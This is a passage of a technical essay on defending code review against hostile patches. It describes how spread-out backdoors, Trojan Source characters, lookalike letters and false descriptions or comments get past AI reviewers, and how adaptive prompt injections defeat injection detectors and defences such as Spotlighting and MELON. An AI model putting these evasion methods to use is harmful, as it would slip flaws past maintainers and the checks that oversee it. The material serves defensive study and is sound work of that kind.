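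Of 427 working attacks of this kind, 24% survived review by Sonnet 5, 17% by Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% by GPT-6-Sol. When the attacker instead hid a flaw in a single assigned task without seeing the developers' fix, at most 2% survived. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

In one attack on OpenEXR, an image library, the first change let a table grow only when needed and checked each index against the table's current size. A later change compared the index with the total number of strings instead, so an index could pass the check and point beyond the end of the table. Each change looked reasonable on its own, and the exploit still worked after all three reviews.

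Unrelated commits made these attacks harder to catch too. On the same 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 80% when it received the full set of commits and 90% when it received only the altered commits and those that depended on them. A maintainer can't reproduce the second condition exactly, because the researchers knew which commits the attacker had edited. Grouping changes by the code they affect and comparing each group with the last audited version might achieve part of that improvement.

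Sonnet 5 often missed these attacks because it never read the relevant code. It saw none of the altered lines in 38% of the spread attacks it missed, whereas it saw at least one in every attack it caught. Across all the experiments, it wrote no test input of its own in 60% of the attacks it missed, compared with 27% of those it caught. This doesn't prove that writing tests helped it catch attacks, since a reviewer is more likely to test code it already suspects. Requiring a reviewer to view every changed line is still a sensible minimum.

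The reviewer's instructions may matter as much as the model. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) divided flaws among three ordinary-looking development tasks and had AI agents review the combined code. The reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of the vulnerable code, or 16.4% when they had access to the full program. When asked to think like an attacker and name a specific weakness before rejecting the code, five reviewers approved between 3.0% and 17.6%.

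The researchers selected the attacks partly for their ability to pass ordinary review, which makes the 24.8% figure higher than it would be for unselected attacks. The selection may also exaggerate the benefit of the new prompt, because that prompt played no part in it. The prompt is easy to try, however. With it, a small open model, Gemma 4, detected 88.4% of the attacks and flagged 4.6% of 608 real pull requests.

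### Whether a program can be proved free of triggers

Testing and review can both miss a trigger. Ideally, a tool would read any program and always answer correctly whether it could reveal the private label. No such tool can exist, as this function shows:

```python
def show(i):
    run(P)              # P can be any program
    return LABELS[3]
```

Suppose the program P takes no input and produces no output. Then `show` reveals the label if and only if P eventually finishes. A tool that could always tell whether `show` leaks the label could therefore always tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

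Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, but usually far too many for a tool to examine one by one.

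The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but particular programs can still have simple safety proofs. In the complete toy fix, indexes 0 to 2 return public labels and any other whole number causes an error, so the function can't return the private label.

A practical checker can therefore classify each patch as safe, unsafe or unknown. A project that accepts only patches proven safe avoids the impossible task of deciding every case. It will refuse some harmless patches because the checker can't prove them safe, and contributors may have to write simpler code.

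### Proving that a patch changes nothing

An equivalence proof suits a patch described as a clean-up because it shows that the old and new versions give the same result for every allowed input. If `old` and `new` are the two versions of `show`, the tool uses a solver to search for a whole number `i` where `old(i)` and `new(i)` differ.

When `old` is the complete fix and `new` is the version with the trigger, the solver returns 730241, an input on which the two differ. If the patch only rewrites the condition as `i < 0 or i >= PUBLIC`, no such input exists. The solver can prove this for every whole number without running the function on each one, so a proof rules out even a trigger that 10¹² random tests would almost certainly miss.

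The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The comparison covers every effect that matters | Both versions return the same label, but one also writes it to a file |
| The model includes everything the program reads | The trigger is a date or machine setting that the model leaves out |
| The proof covers every possible length of input | The tool checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions |
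| The tool and its model of the language are correct | A mistake in either produces a false proof |
| The old version was safe | The new version has the same old flaw |
| Users run the code that the proof covers | The build or release process changes it |

Most patches are meant to change behaviour, so full equivalence is the wrong requirement for them. The project can prove that behaviour stays the same outside the intended change, or prove a security property directly. For `show`, the property is that every call returns one of the first three labels or ends in an error. Somebody has to write the property down, and proving the wrong one can leave the flaw in place.

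The last assumption in the table failed in XZ Utils. A proof about the source code in its public repository would not have covered the extra line in the release packages, and the Linux distributions built from those packages.

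## Filtering the input and what filtering guarantees

A project can stop some of an attacker's material from reaching the reviewer. Programmers call this input validation, but the term covers several operations with different guarantees.

| Operation | What holds for everything that gets through | What honest people lose | What passes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check format and size | Each file has its declared type and a measured size within the limit | Large or deliberately damaged test files | Flaws in well-formed files |
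| Reject special characters | No file contains a character on the banned list | Some text in other languages | Flaws written in ordinary letters |
| Remove comments | The reviewer gets no comments | Explanations and warnings | False claims in names and strings; all code |
| Redact descriptions | The title and description cannot affect the review | The purpose of the change | False claims in comments; all code |
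| Normalise names and layout | Programs that differ only in names and layout look the same | What the names convey | Wrong logic |
| Mark untrusted text as data | Each passage carries a label giving its source | Very little | False claims; instructions that the model follows anyway |
| Classify text as hostile | The detector's score is below a threshold | Honest text that the detector flags | Text that the detector misjudges; flaws in code |

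A format check has to measure a file rather than trust its declared properties. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists archives with false declared sizes, archives that write outside the intended folder, and programs named to look like text files. A filter can count the bytes as it unpacks an archive and stop at a limit. But the XZ Utils backdoor arrived in what looked like test data, and a compression library needs damaged archives to test its error handling. A strict check would reject those legitimate files too.

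### Trojan Source, a problem with an exact rule

Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible control characters that change the order in which characters appear on screen. They exist to support languages that run from right to left, such as Hebrew and Arabic. Compilers, however, read characters in the order the file stores them. Boucher and Anderson (2023) used this difference in *Trojan Source* to write code that looks like one program but compiles as another.

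Suppose the toy program is in C and the reviewer's screen shows a limit check:

```c
/* public labels only */ if (i >= PUBLIC) return NULL;
```

With hidden control characters in the comment, the compiler could be reading this:

```c
/* if (i >= PUBLIC) return NULL; public labels only */
```

The whole line is a comment, so the program has no check. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

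They list nine control characters that matter for this attack, and a few lines of code can reject every file that contains one:

```python
BANNED = {*range(0x202A, 0x202F), *range(0x2066, 0x206A)}

def accept(text):
    return not any(ord(c) in BANNED for c in text)
```

This rule requires no judgement about what the code does or why somebody wrote it, and knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker get any of the nine characters past it. A program that needs to print one of them can use an escape sequence, which gives the character's number in ordinary letters and digits. Boucher and Anderson also suggest a milder rule that bans only unterminated control characters, meaning those not closed within the comment or string. This would still let honest programmers mix languages in their comments.

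The list has to be complete, though. The compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, rejected some of the nine characters before the researchers disclosed the attack, but the attack worked with the ones it accepted.

The rule is also a poor detector of malice. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for unterminated control characters and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8% of them as false positives, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages. The false positives matter little for a filter, because rejecting every match would have affected fewer than eight commits per million, and honest authors could have corrected their commits.

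Toolmakers responded to the problem in different ways. Rust's compiler now reports an error and GCC, a C compiler, gives a warning, while the Java team considered it a problem for code editors. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) told users they could ignore the new banner if they had used the characters intentionally. Nobody sees a banner in an unattended pipeline, so a project should have its integration service reject files that contain these characters.

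### Characters that the rule misses

A ban on nine characters doesn't prevent every misleading display. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives a line of Rust that appears to shift a number's bits right but shifts them left. The line uses right-to-left marks, which aren't among the nine. An Ada example misleads the reader with ordinary Hebrew letters and no control characters. The Consortium therefore argues against a ban and recommends that editors display code according to its structure.

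Filters can also miss lookalike letters. As a demonstration, a contributor to curl, a tool for transferring data, replaced a letter in a web address with an identical-looking one from outside the basic English character set. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) reports that no human reviewer or automated check noticed.

Criminals have also used invisible characters. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* describes GlassWorm, a campaign that investigators traced across hundreds of open-source components in March 2026. According to Endor Labs, a security company, an earlier wave hid its code in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set which form of the preceding character is displayed. The warnings after Trojan Source had focused on other characters.

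Hidden text can also reach a model without a person seeing it. Isbarov and colleagues describe an earlier attack, the Rules File Backdoor, that used invisible characters to hide instructions in coding assistants' settings files. GitHub (2025) now warns more generally that code containing hidden text can be misinterpreted, "especially by AI".

A list of permitted characters is safer than a list of banned ones, because the project doesn't have to predict which characters an attacker will use next. curl now limits most of its files to ASCII (basic English letters, digits and punctuation), and its integration service fails if it finds anything else outside a short list of exceptions. This stops all the character tricks described so far, but it would be a serious burden for a project whose developers write comments in Hebrew.

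Text limited to ASCII can still mislead. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of GPT models reading code, includes the backspace character among its attacks because it can hide other characters. A project should therefore also reject ASCII control characters it doesn't need. Even then, a capital I can pass for a lowercase l, as in the fake PayPal address that Boucher and Anderson date to July 2000.

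The filter should reject the file instead of cleaning a copy for the reviewer. If it cleans the copy but the build uses the original, the reviewer again reads a different program from the one being compiled.

### Why no such rule exists for a misleading sentence

The claim that every caller already rejects negative numbers may be true in one project and false in another. A filter that receives only the text of the claim, such as a list of banned words, must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. A checker that searches for the callers can do better, but it is then reviewing the code as well as filtering the input.

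### Removing descriptions and comments

A project that can't tell true claims from false ones can hide both from the reviewer. In the first version of their study, Mitropoulos and colleagues tested this on hostile patches that had already got past a reviewer. They counted a patch as missed if the reviewer either approved it outright or gave mixed advice.

| Reviewer | Missed with a false description | Defence | Then detected |
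|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 12 of 34 | Instruction to ignore the title, description and commit messages | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Code | 16 of 17 | Description removed | 11 of 16 (68.75%) |
| Claude Code | The same 16 | Description removed and the instruction added | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |

Copilot could still read the false description, so the instruction alone was enough in that test. A similar instruction failed against the forged scan reports in the study by Shahriar and colleagues, so such an instruction isn't a dependable defence by itself.

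Five patches got past Claude Code even without their descriptions. In at least two of these cases, it relied on a code comment that the attacker had also written. It wrote in one review that "the added comment correctly explains this behavior". The same group later removed the comments as well, which took away the attacker's advantage.

The researchers retested only the misses and didn't repeat the original reviews for comparison, so some of the recoveries could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all 12 of Copilot's, because even if each verdict had a 50% probability of changing in a second review, all 12 would change only about once in 4,000 trials. A bigger gap is that the tests included no harmless patches, so they don't measure how many honest contributions the defences would cause a reviewer to reject.

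Thornton tested comment removal separately. The table gives the share of flaws that each model detected.

| Model | Code that never had comments | With false comments | After removing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 96.9% |

Thornton concludes that removing comments hurts weaker models because they lose helpful context, but the evidence for this is thin. The comments in this test were hostile, and removing them returned DeepSeek to its score on code without comments. The scores in the last column also seem to come from about 290 reviews each, compared with about 100 in the other columns, so the mix of programs probably differs. A safer conclusion is that removing comments made little difference in a test where false comments had done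 little harm.

But honest comments can matter a great deal. In the toy program, the comment "only the first three may be shown" states the security rule most clearly. A reviewer who never reads it has less reason to object when `show(3)` returns a label. Some comments also control the build or turn off a checking tool, so somebody has to look at them.

Reviewing the code both with and without comments avoids having to choose between keeping and removing them. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if either review found it, which recovered 20 of the 57 flaws that the models had missed with false comments, compared with 17 when comments were simply removed. The double review costs twice as much and could raise more false alarms, which Thornton didn't measure. A filter with about 30 patterns for suspicious comments recovered none of the 57, presumably because the comments hadn't caused most of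 those misses.

### Normalising names and layout

A formatter rewrites code with standard spacing and line breaks. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a thesis on detecting tampered compilers, notes that reformatting exposes code an attacker has indented so far that some editors don't show it.

Mitropoulos and colleagues also suggest normalising names, since an attacker could give an unsafe function a reassuring name such as `sanitizeInput`. One way is to replace each distinct name with a numbered label. This has the useful side effect of exposing lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium gives a C program that appears to set every cell of a table to zero, but a counter in the inner loop is a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin i. A simplified version with numbered names makes the mistake visible:

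```c
for (int v1 = 0; v1 < v2; ++v1)
    for (int v3 = 0; v3 < v4; ++v3)
        v5[v1][v1] = 0;      /* should be v5[v1][v3] */
```

The program clears only the diagonal. But numbered names also hide useful information. If `PUBLIC` becomes `v2` in the toy program, a reviewer can no longer tell that the limit protects anything, so the normalised version works best as a second view beside the original. It also won't reliably expose the subtly altered routines that Bernstein and colleagues studied, which misled models even when the names were random.

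### Marking and detecting hostile text

Some defences keep the untrusted text and try to stop the model from following instructions in it. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The surrounding software can apply the markers correctly, but it can't ensure that the model ignores instructions in the text marked as untrusted.

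*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). Its automated, adaptive attacks tried a text, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injected instructions, the success rate was 2% for the fixed attacks and 96% for the adaptive ones.

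Separate detectors did little better. When attackers could see the detector's confidence score, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine requests, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless requests.

Even a low miss rate offers limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If a detector misses 5% of an attacker's rewordings and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. If the detector is publicly available, the attacker can make them in private.

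Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Attackers who knew this succeeded 95% of the time with text that took effect only in the real run, much like a conditional payload with its trigger written in English.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, because an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. That should make an attack harder, but Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* also suggests using signals that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from, and this approach seems more promising. A project can record the source of each text without using a model to evaluate it.

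Some evidence is more favourable to detectors. *PIShield* (2025) describes a detector that uses a model's internal features, and reports low miss rates against attacks designed to evade it. It also suggests that text written to escape detection may be less effective as an attack. But the detector's designers ran these tests themselves, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites successful attacks on other detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks could reduce jailbreak detection to near zero, and that harmless prompts that sounded malicious caused false alarms. Such false alarms could be common in code review, since honest security patches often discuss attacks.

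*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Similar code can stop an AI reviewer from publishing a known password, but it can't identify a bad approval, because "approve" is the same word whether or not an attacker influenced the verdict.

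Most of these experiments tested general assistants, so the success rates may differ for code reviewers. A project can measure its own rate with a procedure that *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes for web agents. The tester defines what counts as a successful attack and tries a known injection. After each failure, the tester resets the environment and has a model revise the injection.

### Valid code with a harmful meaning

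A vulnerable patch can pass all these filters because it can be well-formed code. The earlier toy patch that dropped the lower limit from `show` is short, uses only ASCII, has a standard layout and contains no comments, misleading names or instructions to a model. It also needs no description. Every filter in the table at the start of this section can accept it, and `show(-1)` then returns the private label.

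Reversing a security fix restores vulnerable code that the project's developers once wrote and accepted, so a filter that checks only form has no basis for rejecting it.

Rice's theorem points to the same limit. A program can always check whether a file's text contains a particular character, but it may be unable to determine whether the code can reveal a private label, because that depends on what the code computes.

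### What filtering still achieves

Filtering can still help, because an attacker who can use only code has fewer ways to succeed. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, the attacker succeeded less than half as often when it could change only the code as when it could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer. Hiding the description and replies from the reviewer should remove much of that advantage, although the researchers didn't test this.

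Filtering also makes later checks easier to interpret. If a project permits only visible ASCII characters, spaces, tabs and ordinary line breaks, a reviewer can be confident that the compiler isn't reading hidden characters. If the first review excludes descriptions and comments, an approval can't be based on a false claim in them. Reviewers still have to find flaws in the code, and tests can help with that.

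The character check should run first, before the comment remover, and cover the exact files that the project will build. The Unicode Consortium gives an example in which an editor displays a line break that a C compiler doesn't recognise, so a safety check that appears on its own line is part of the comment above it. A comment remover that recognised the line break would leave the safety check in the reviewer's copy, even though the compiled program doesn't have it.

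After one reviewer has checked the patch without its descriptions and comments, a second reviewer can read them and test each claim. An injection detector can also run, since Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. An alarm is a good reason for a maintainer to look more closely, but the lack of an alarm shouldn't count in the patch's favour.

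## Testing the patch again independently and what agreement shows

A second check on a patch is useful only if it can catch what the first one missed. Rerunning the first toy patch's four test calls on another machine would give the same four passes, because none of them is `show(-1)`.

### What has to be independent

Wu and colleagues advise against calling a check simply "independent", because two checks can be separate in one respect and share a weakness in another. For a maintainer, five questions cover most of the ways two checks can differ.

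| Question | Answer that weakens the second check | What can then get past both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tests? | The patch's author | Inputs that the author overlooked or left out, such as `show(-1)` |
| Could the submitter see the tests or their results? | Yes | A patch that the submitter revised until it passed |
| Which model or tool judges the patch? | The same one as before | Code that it misreads every time |
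| Where do the expected results come from? | The same bug report or reference fix | A mistake or a lie in that source |
| Which machine builds and runs the code? | The same one as before | A tampered compiler, library or harness |

Moving the toy tests to a new machine changes only the last answer. The move could expose tampering on the old machine, but the tests would still miss the negative index. Similarly, two testers at different companies who never spoke would both accept the `support` option if they both used the false story about support staff as their specification.

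Wu and colleagues treat a test as seen once its result has influenced the patch, even if the submitter never reads the test. They describe a study in which two older models wrote patches that were checked with automatically generated tests. Of the patches that passed, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed tests that the researchers had withheld. After the models revised their patches using the results of the generated tests, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests. But the number that passed them and failed the withheld tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

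### Why running the same check again adds little

Repeating an ordinary test gives the same result unless the bug is intermittent, but an AI reviewer's verdict can vary, so repeating its review recovers some misses. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *The History Is the Detector*. Their system turns past security fixes into search rules, uses them to find suspicious places in a program, and has a model judge each place. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, with the same model and the same 8,115 places to judge.

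Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws. The ten runs together reported 243, of which only 56 appeared in every run. Repetition clearly turned up new reports, but it found few additional real vulnerabilities. Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. A typical run found one of them, and all ten together found four. More runs could not have found 16 of the 21, which never reached the model because the search rules missed 14 and a filter removed two.

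Using a different model added few new findings. Ten runs of the small model flagged 97–99% of the places that each of three other models flagged in a single run. All the models judged the same preselected places, so none of them could flag a place the selection had missed. If a maintainer sends a second reviewer the same extract of a patch, that reviewer also can't see what the extract leaves out.

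### Running the second check

The steps below assume a sealed machine and the main branch's own build scripts.

1. Fetch the submitted version by its commit hash, a fingerprint that Git computes from the contents and history. A branch name can point to different code an hour later.
2. Build the program from clean sources on a new machine, without reusing compiled files from the first check.
3. Run tests that the submitter hasn't seen.
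4. Run the PoC on the program without the patch, then with it.
5. Search for other inputs that cause the same harm.
6. Save the hash, results and logs where neither the submitter nor the tested code can change them.

An open-source project's tests are usually public, so the third step takes some planning. A maintainer can write tests for the security property before reading the patch and publish them after the decision. For `show`, the property is that no index returns "PRIVATE". If the patch fails, an honest author needs to know why, but once the maintainer tells them, the next round needs new tests.

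The fourth step tests both the original and the patched program because a broken set-up can look like a successful fix. `show(3)` must return the private label on the original toy program and end in an error on the patched one. If it ends in an error on both, perhaps because the program never loaded, the test doesn't show whether the patch works.

Many patches don't claim to fix a vulnerability, so they come without a PoC. A project can still replay the PoCs for vulnerabilities it has already fixed. These should fail both before and after the patch, and if one starts working again, the patch has reopened an old flaw. An attacker's patch that removes the lower limit from `show` would fail this test as long as the project had kept the PoC `show(-1)`.

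*The History Is the Detector* also shows why the sixth step matters. The system writes patches for some of the flaws it finds and tests them in three runs. The PoC must work on the original program, fail on the patched one and work again once the patch is removed. This test design was sound, and all 23 patches passed. But Wu, Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that the AI worker that wrote the patches also transcribed the results from the program's output, and that they didn't rerun the tests themselves.

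Eleven of the 23 flaws were in OpenAI's Python library, and the rest were in practice programs. But elsewhere the paper lists no findings with runtime evidence for that library. The two accounts may come from different runs, and repeating the tests independently could have resolved the discrepancy.

For the fifth step, Iranmanesh and colleagues have one agent attack each patch that another agent writes. The attacking agent tries to reach the same weakness through a different input, encoding, entry point or neighbouring path. The final patch must also block each new exploit it finds. The surrounding software undoes any edit the attacking agent makes to the program and any edit the repairing agent makes to the proof-of-concept exploits, so neither agent can succeed by changing the other's work.

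The search found exploits for 41% of the patches in the first round. It found another exploit in 15 of the 41 runs that entered the second round, 8 of 15 in the third and 4 of 8 in the fourth. The four runs that succeeded in the fourth round ended because they ran out of budget, so their patches may well have had further gaps.

Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the finished patches with PoCs that neither agent had seen. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of these attacks, while patches written in a single pass blocked 78.1%. The search raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09, which is cheap enough for any patch that touches security code. However, a search that finds nothing shows only that this attacker failed within its budget.

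### How correlation changes the value of a second pass

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of flawed patches. If their misses are independent, 4% of flawed patches (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. The share is higher if the checks tend to miss the same patches.

Let q be each check's miss rate. The correlation r compares how often both checks miss with how often they would by coincidence:

r = (P(both miss) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

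Here q² is the rate under independence. The denominator, q(1 − q), is the variance of a single check's result when 1 stands for a miss and 0 for a catch. Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = q² + r q(1 − q)

For q = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation | Both checks miss | Second check catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 10% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

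At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many flawed patches pass both checks as would if the checks were independent. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the last column shows, a second check that normally catches 80% of flaws catches only 40% of those the first check missed.

These rates are averages over a set of flawed patches. If every draft had the same chance of passing both checks, an attacker who can run both in private would need about 17 drafts for an even chance of getting one through at a rate of 4%, and about six at 12%. Reducing the correlation between the checks therefore increases the number of drafts the attacker needs, and denying them access to one check prevents them from testing drafts against it in advance.

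### Programmers and models make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before AI reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Some engineers also proposed that if two versions gave the same output in testing, testers could assume it was right without working out the answer themselves.

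In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran the versions on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

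Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

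Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. The agents produced 48 versions that passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions contained the same geometry error. They should have calculated the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

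Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the two versions used different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131, though voting can't correct an error that at least two of them share. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one version that had failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the average for a single version is about 173.

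Contest-style programming problems show the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve models' solutions to 224 problems. Voting among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt's wording.

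Those studies concern programs that models write. For models acting as judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

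effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

However many judges were added, if their correlation stayed the same, they would never be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.39). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the sentence pairs. Part of this may reflect the task, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed. No comparable figure exists for code reviewers, so 0.39 is a reason to doubt that their judgments are independent, but not a number to use in planning.

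Choosing AI reviewers from different companies should make their errors somewhat more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors correlate more between models that share a developer or base architecture. But it also finds that errors correlate more between more accurate models, so the two best reviewers available may share more errors than two mediocre ones. Pairing an AI reviewer with a different kind of check, such as running a proof-of-concept exploit, is probably better than adding a second AI reviewer.

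A system that looks for disagreement can't detect shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models make the same error consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

### Five defences against attacks that had already worked

Gong and colleagues took the 33 attacks in which revised code had got past a Claude Sonnet 5 reviewer and repeated them against five stronger defences, which used several kinds of second check. The attacker could again read the reviewer's objections and revise the code over five rounds. The table shows how many attacks each defence was still stopping after the first and last rounds. The costs cover all 33 attacks.

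| Defence | Stopped after round 1 | Stopped after round 5 | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original review) | 23 | 0 | $12 |
| Stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 26 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis of the changed files | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Inspect the whole diff again each round | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Check whether the root cause is gone | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Run a supplied PoC | 30 | 29 | $73 |

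The stronger model cost the most and stopped the fewest attacks. It reversed eight of its 26 initial rejections as the attacker revised the code, while the reviewer with the proof of concept reversed only one.

Some of these gains are probably due to chance. Gong and colleagues chose the 33 attacks because each had beaten the original reviewer once, and didn't report rerunning that reviewer on them. Results for individual vulnerabilities had already varied a lot between runs, so some of the 18 to 23 attacks that the ordinary defences stopped might have failed anyway. The differences between those defences are also too small to rank them reliably.

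Root-cause review worked when the reviewer tested the right property. In jquery-validation, a library that checks web forms, the reviewer ran a crafted input through the revised text-matching rule and found that processing was still slow. In msgpackr, which packs data into a compact format, the reviewer checked whether an attacker could modify JavaScript's shared object templates, but the actual flaw was uncontrolled recursion while building an error message, so it approved code that still crashed.

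#### Why the supplied PoC missed four attacks

Gong and colleagues give three explanations for the four misses. In some cases, the flaw survived on a path or type of input that the PoC didn't cover. For example, the patch for url-parse, a library that splits web addresses into their parts, protected only HTTP addresses. The reviewer noticed the same behaviour with other kinds of address but still approved the patch. The other explanations were that the reviewer had substituted a test for a different flaw, and that the tools needed to run the program weren't available.

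This defence only instructed an AI reviewer to run the PoC, so the reviewer could still run a different test or approve the patch without a result. Ordinary software could run the PoC instead and block approval unless the PoC ran to completion without causing harm. That should prevent both kinds of miss. Paths that the PoC doesn't cover still require the search for variants described earlier.

Gong and colleagues treat the supplied PoC as an idealised reference because a maintainer doesn't normally have an exploit for a flaw that an attacker has hidden. But these attacks all began by undoing an old security fix, so a project that keeps its old PoCs could run much the same check against this type of attack, though not against a new flaw.

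#### What it means that every attack was stopped at least once

Each of the 33 attacks was stopped by at least one of the five defences, and seven were stopped by all five. The four defences that need no PoC together stopped 30 attacks, and only the supplied PoC stopped the other three. If those four defences had missed attacks independently, fewer than one of the 33 would be expected to beat them all. The numbers are small, but three such attacks is consistent with the shared errors in the other studies.

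These totals don't measure how well the defences would work together. Each defence ran separately, and the attacker revised the code to satisfy that defence alone, so one defence often rejected a different version from the one another approved. To beat a combined defence, the attacker would have to satisfy every check with the same code, which should be harder, but they would also receive objections from every check. Gong and colleagues recommend research on combined defences but didn't test one.

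Combining the five defences' verdicts by majority vote could discard a correct objection from one of them. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A project can instead hold any patch that a single defence rejects for a maintainer to review.

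That rule is practical only if false alarms are rare. All five defences and the original reviewer approved the developers' real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, with no rejections in 198 reviews. With only 33 fixes per defence, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 9%. Ordinary contributions are also likely to be messier than these fixes, which developers had already finished and accepted.

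### Choosing among several patches

A project can have several agents each write a patch for a known bug and then compare the patches. Team Atlanta tried this with the patches from its trial on 63 vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the team gave GPT-5.3 Codex the patches that had passed every automatic check and asked it to choose the one most likely to be correct. The model received no hints about which patches were wrong.

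The researchers varied the number of agents from three to ten. On vulnerabilities where at least one patch was wrong, almost every group size chose correct patches more often than any single agent produced them, and the remaining sizes tied with the best agent. Three agents gave the best average result. Adding more raised the cost but didn't reliably improve the results.

Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches works because their differences are informative. For the toy `join` function, one patch might enlarge the buffer while another corrects the count. A reviewer who sees both has a reason to ask how much space the result needs, and working that out shows that the enlarged buffer eventually overflows. Choosing the most common patch would be worse, because two agents could easily both enlarge the buffer.

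The selector can't choose a correct patch if all three agents in a group make the same mistake. For one vulnerability based on Log4j2, a Java logging library, the correct fix was to turn off a remote lookup feature entirely, but many of the agents tried to allow it for selected protocols.

This trial did not include an attacker. A stranger who submits one of the candidate patches can make it look the neatest. Candidates based on the same misleading bug report may also share its false requirement. It is safer to have a separate agent fix the reproduced bug without seeing the stranger's patch, then examine each difference in behaviour between the two patches.

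### Independent builds and compilers

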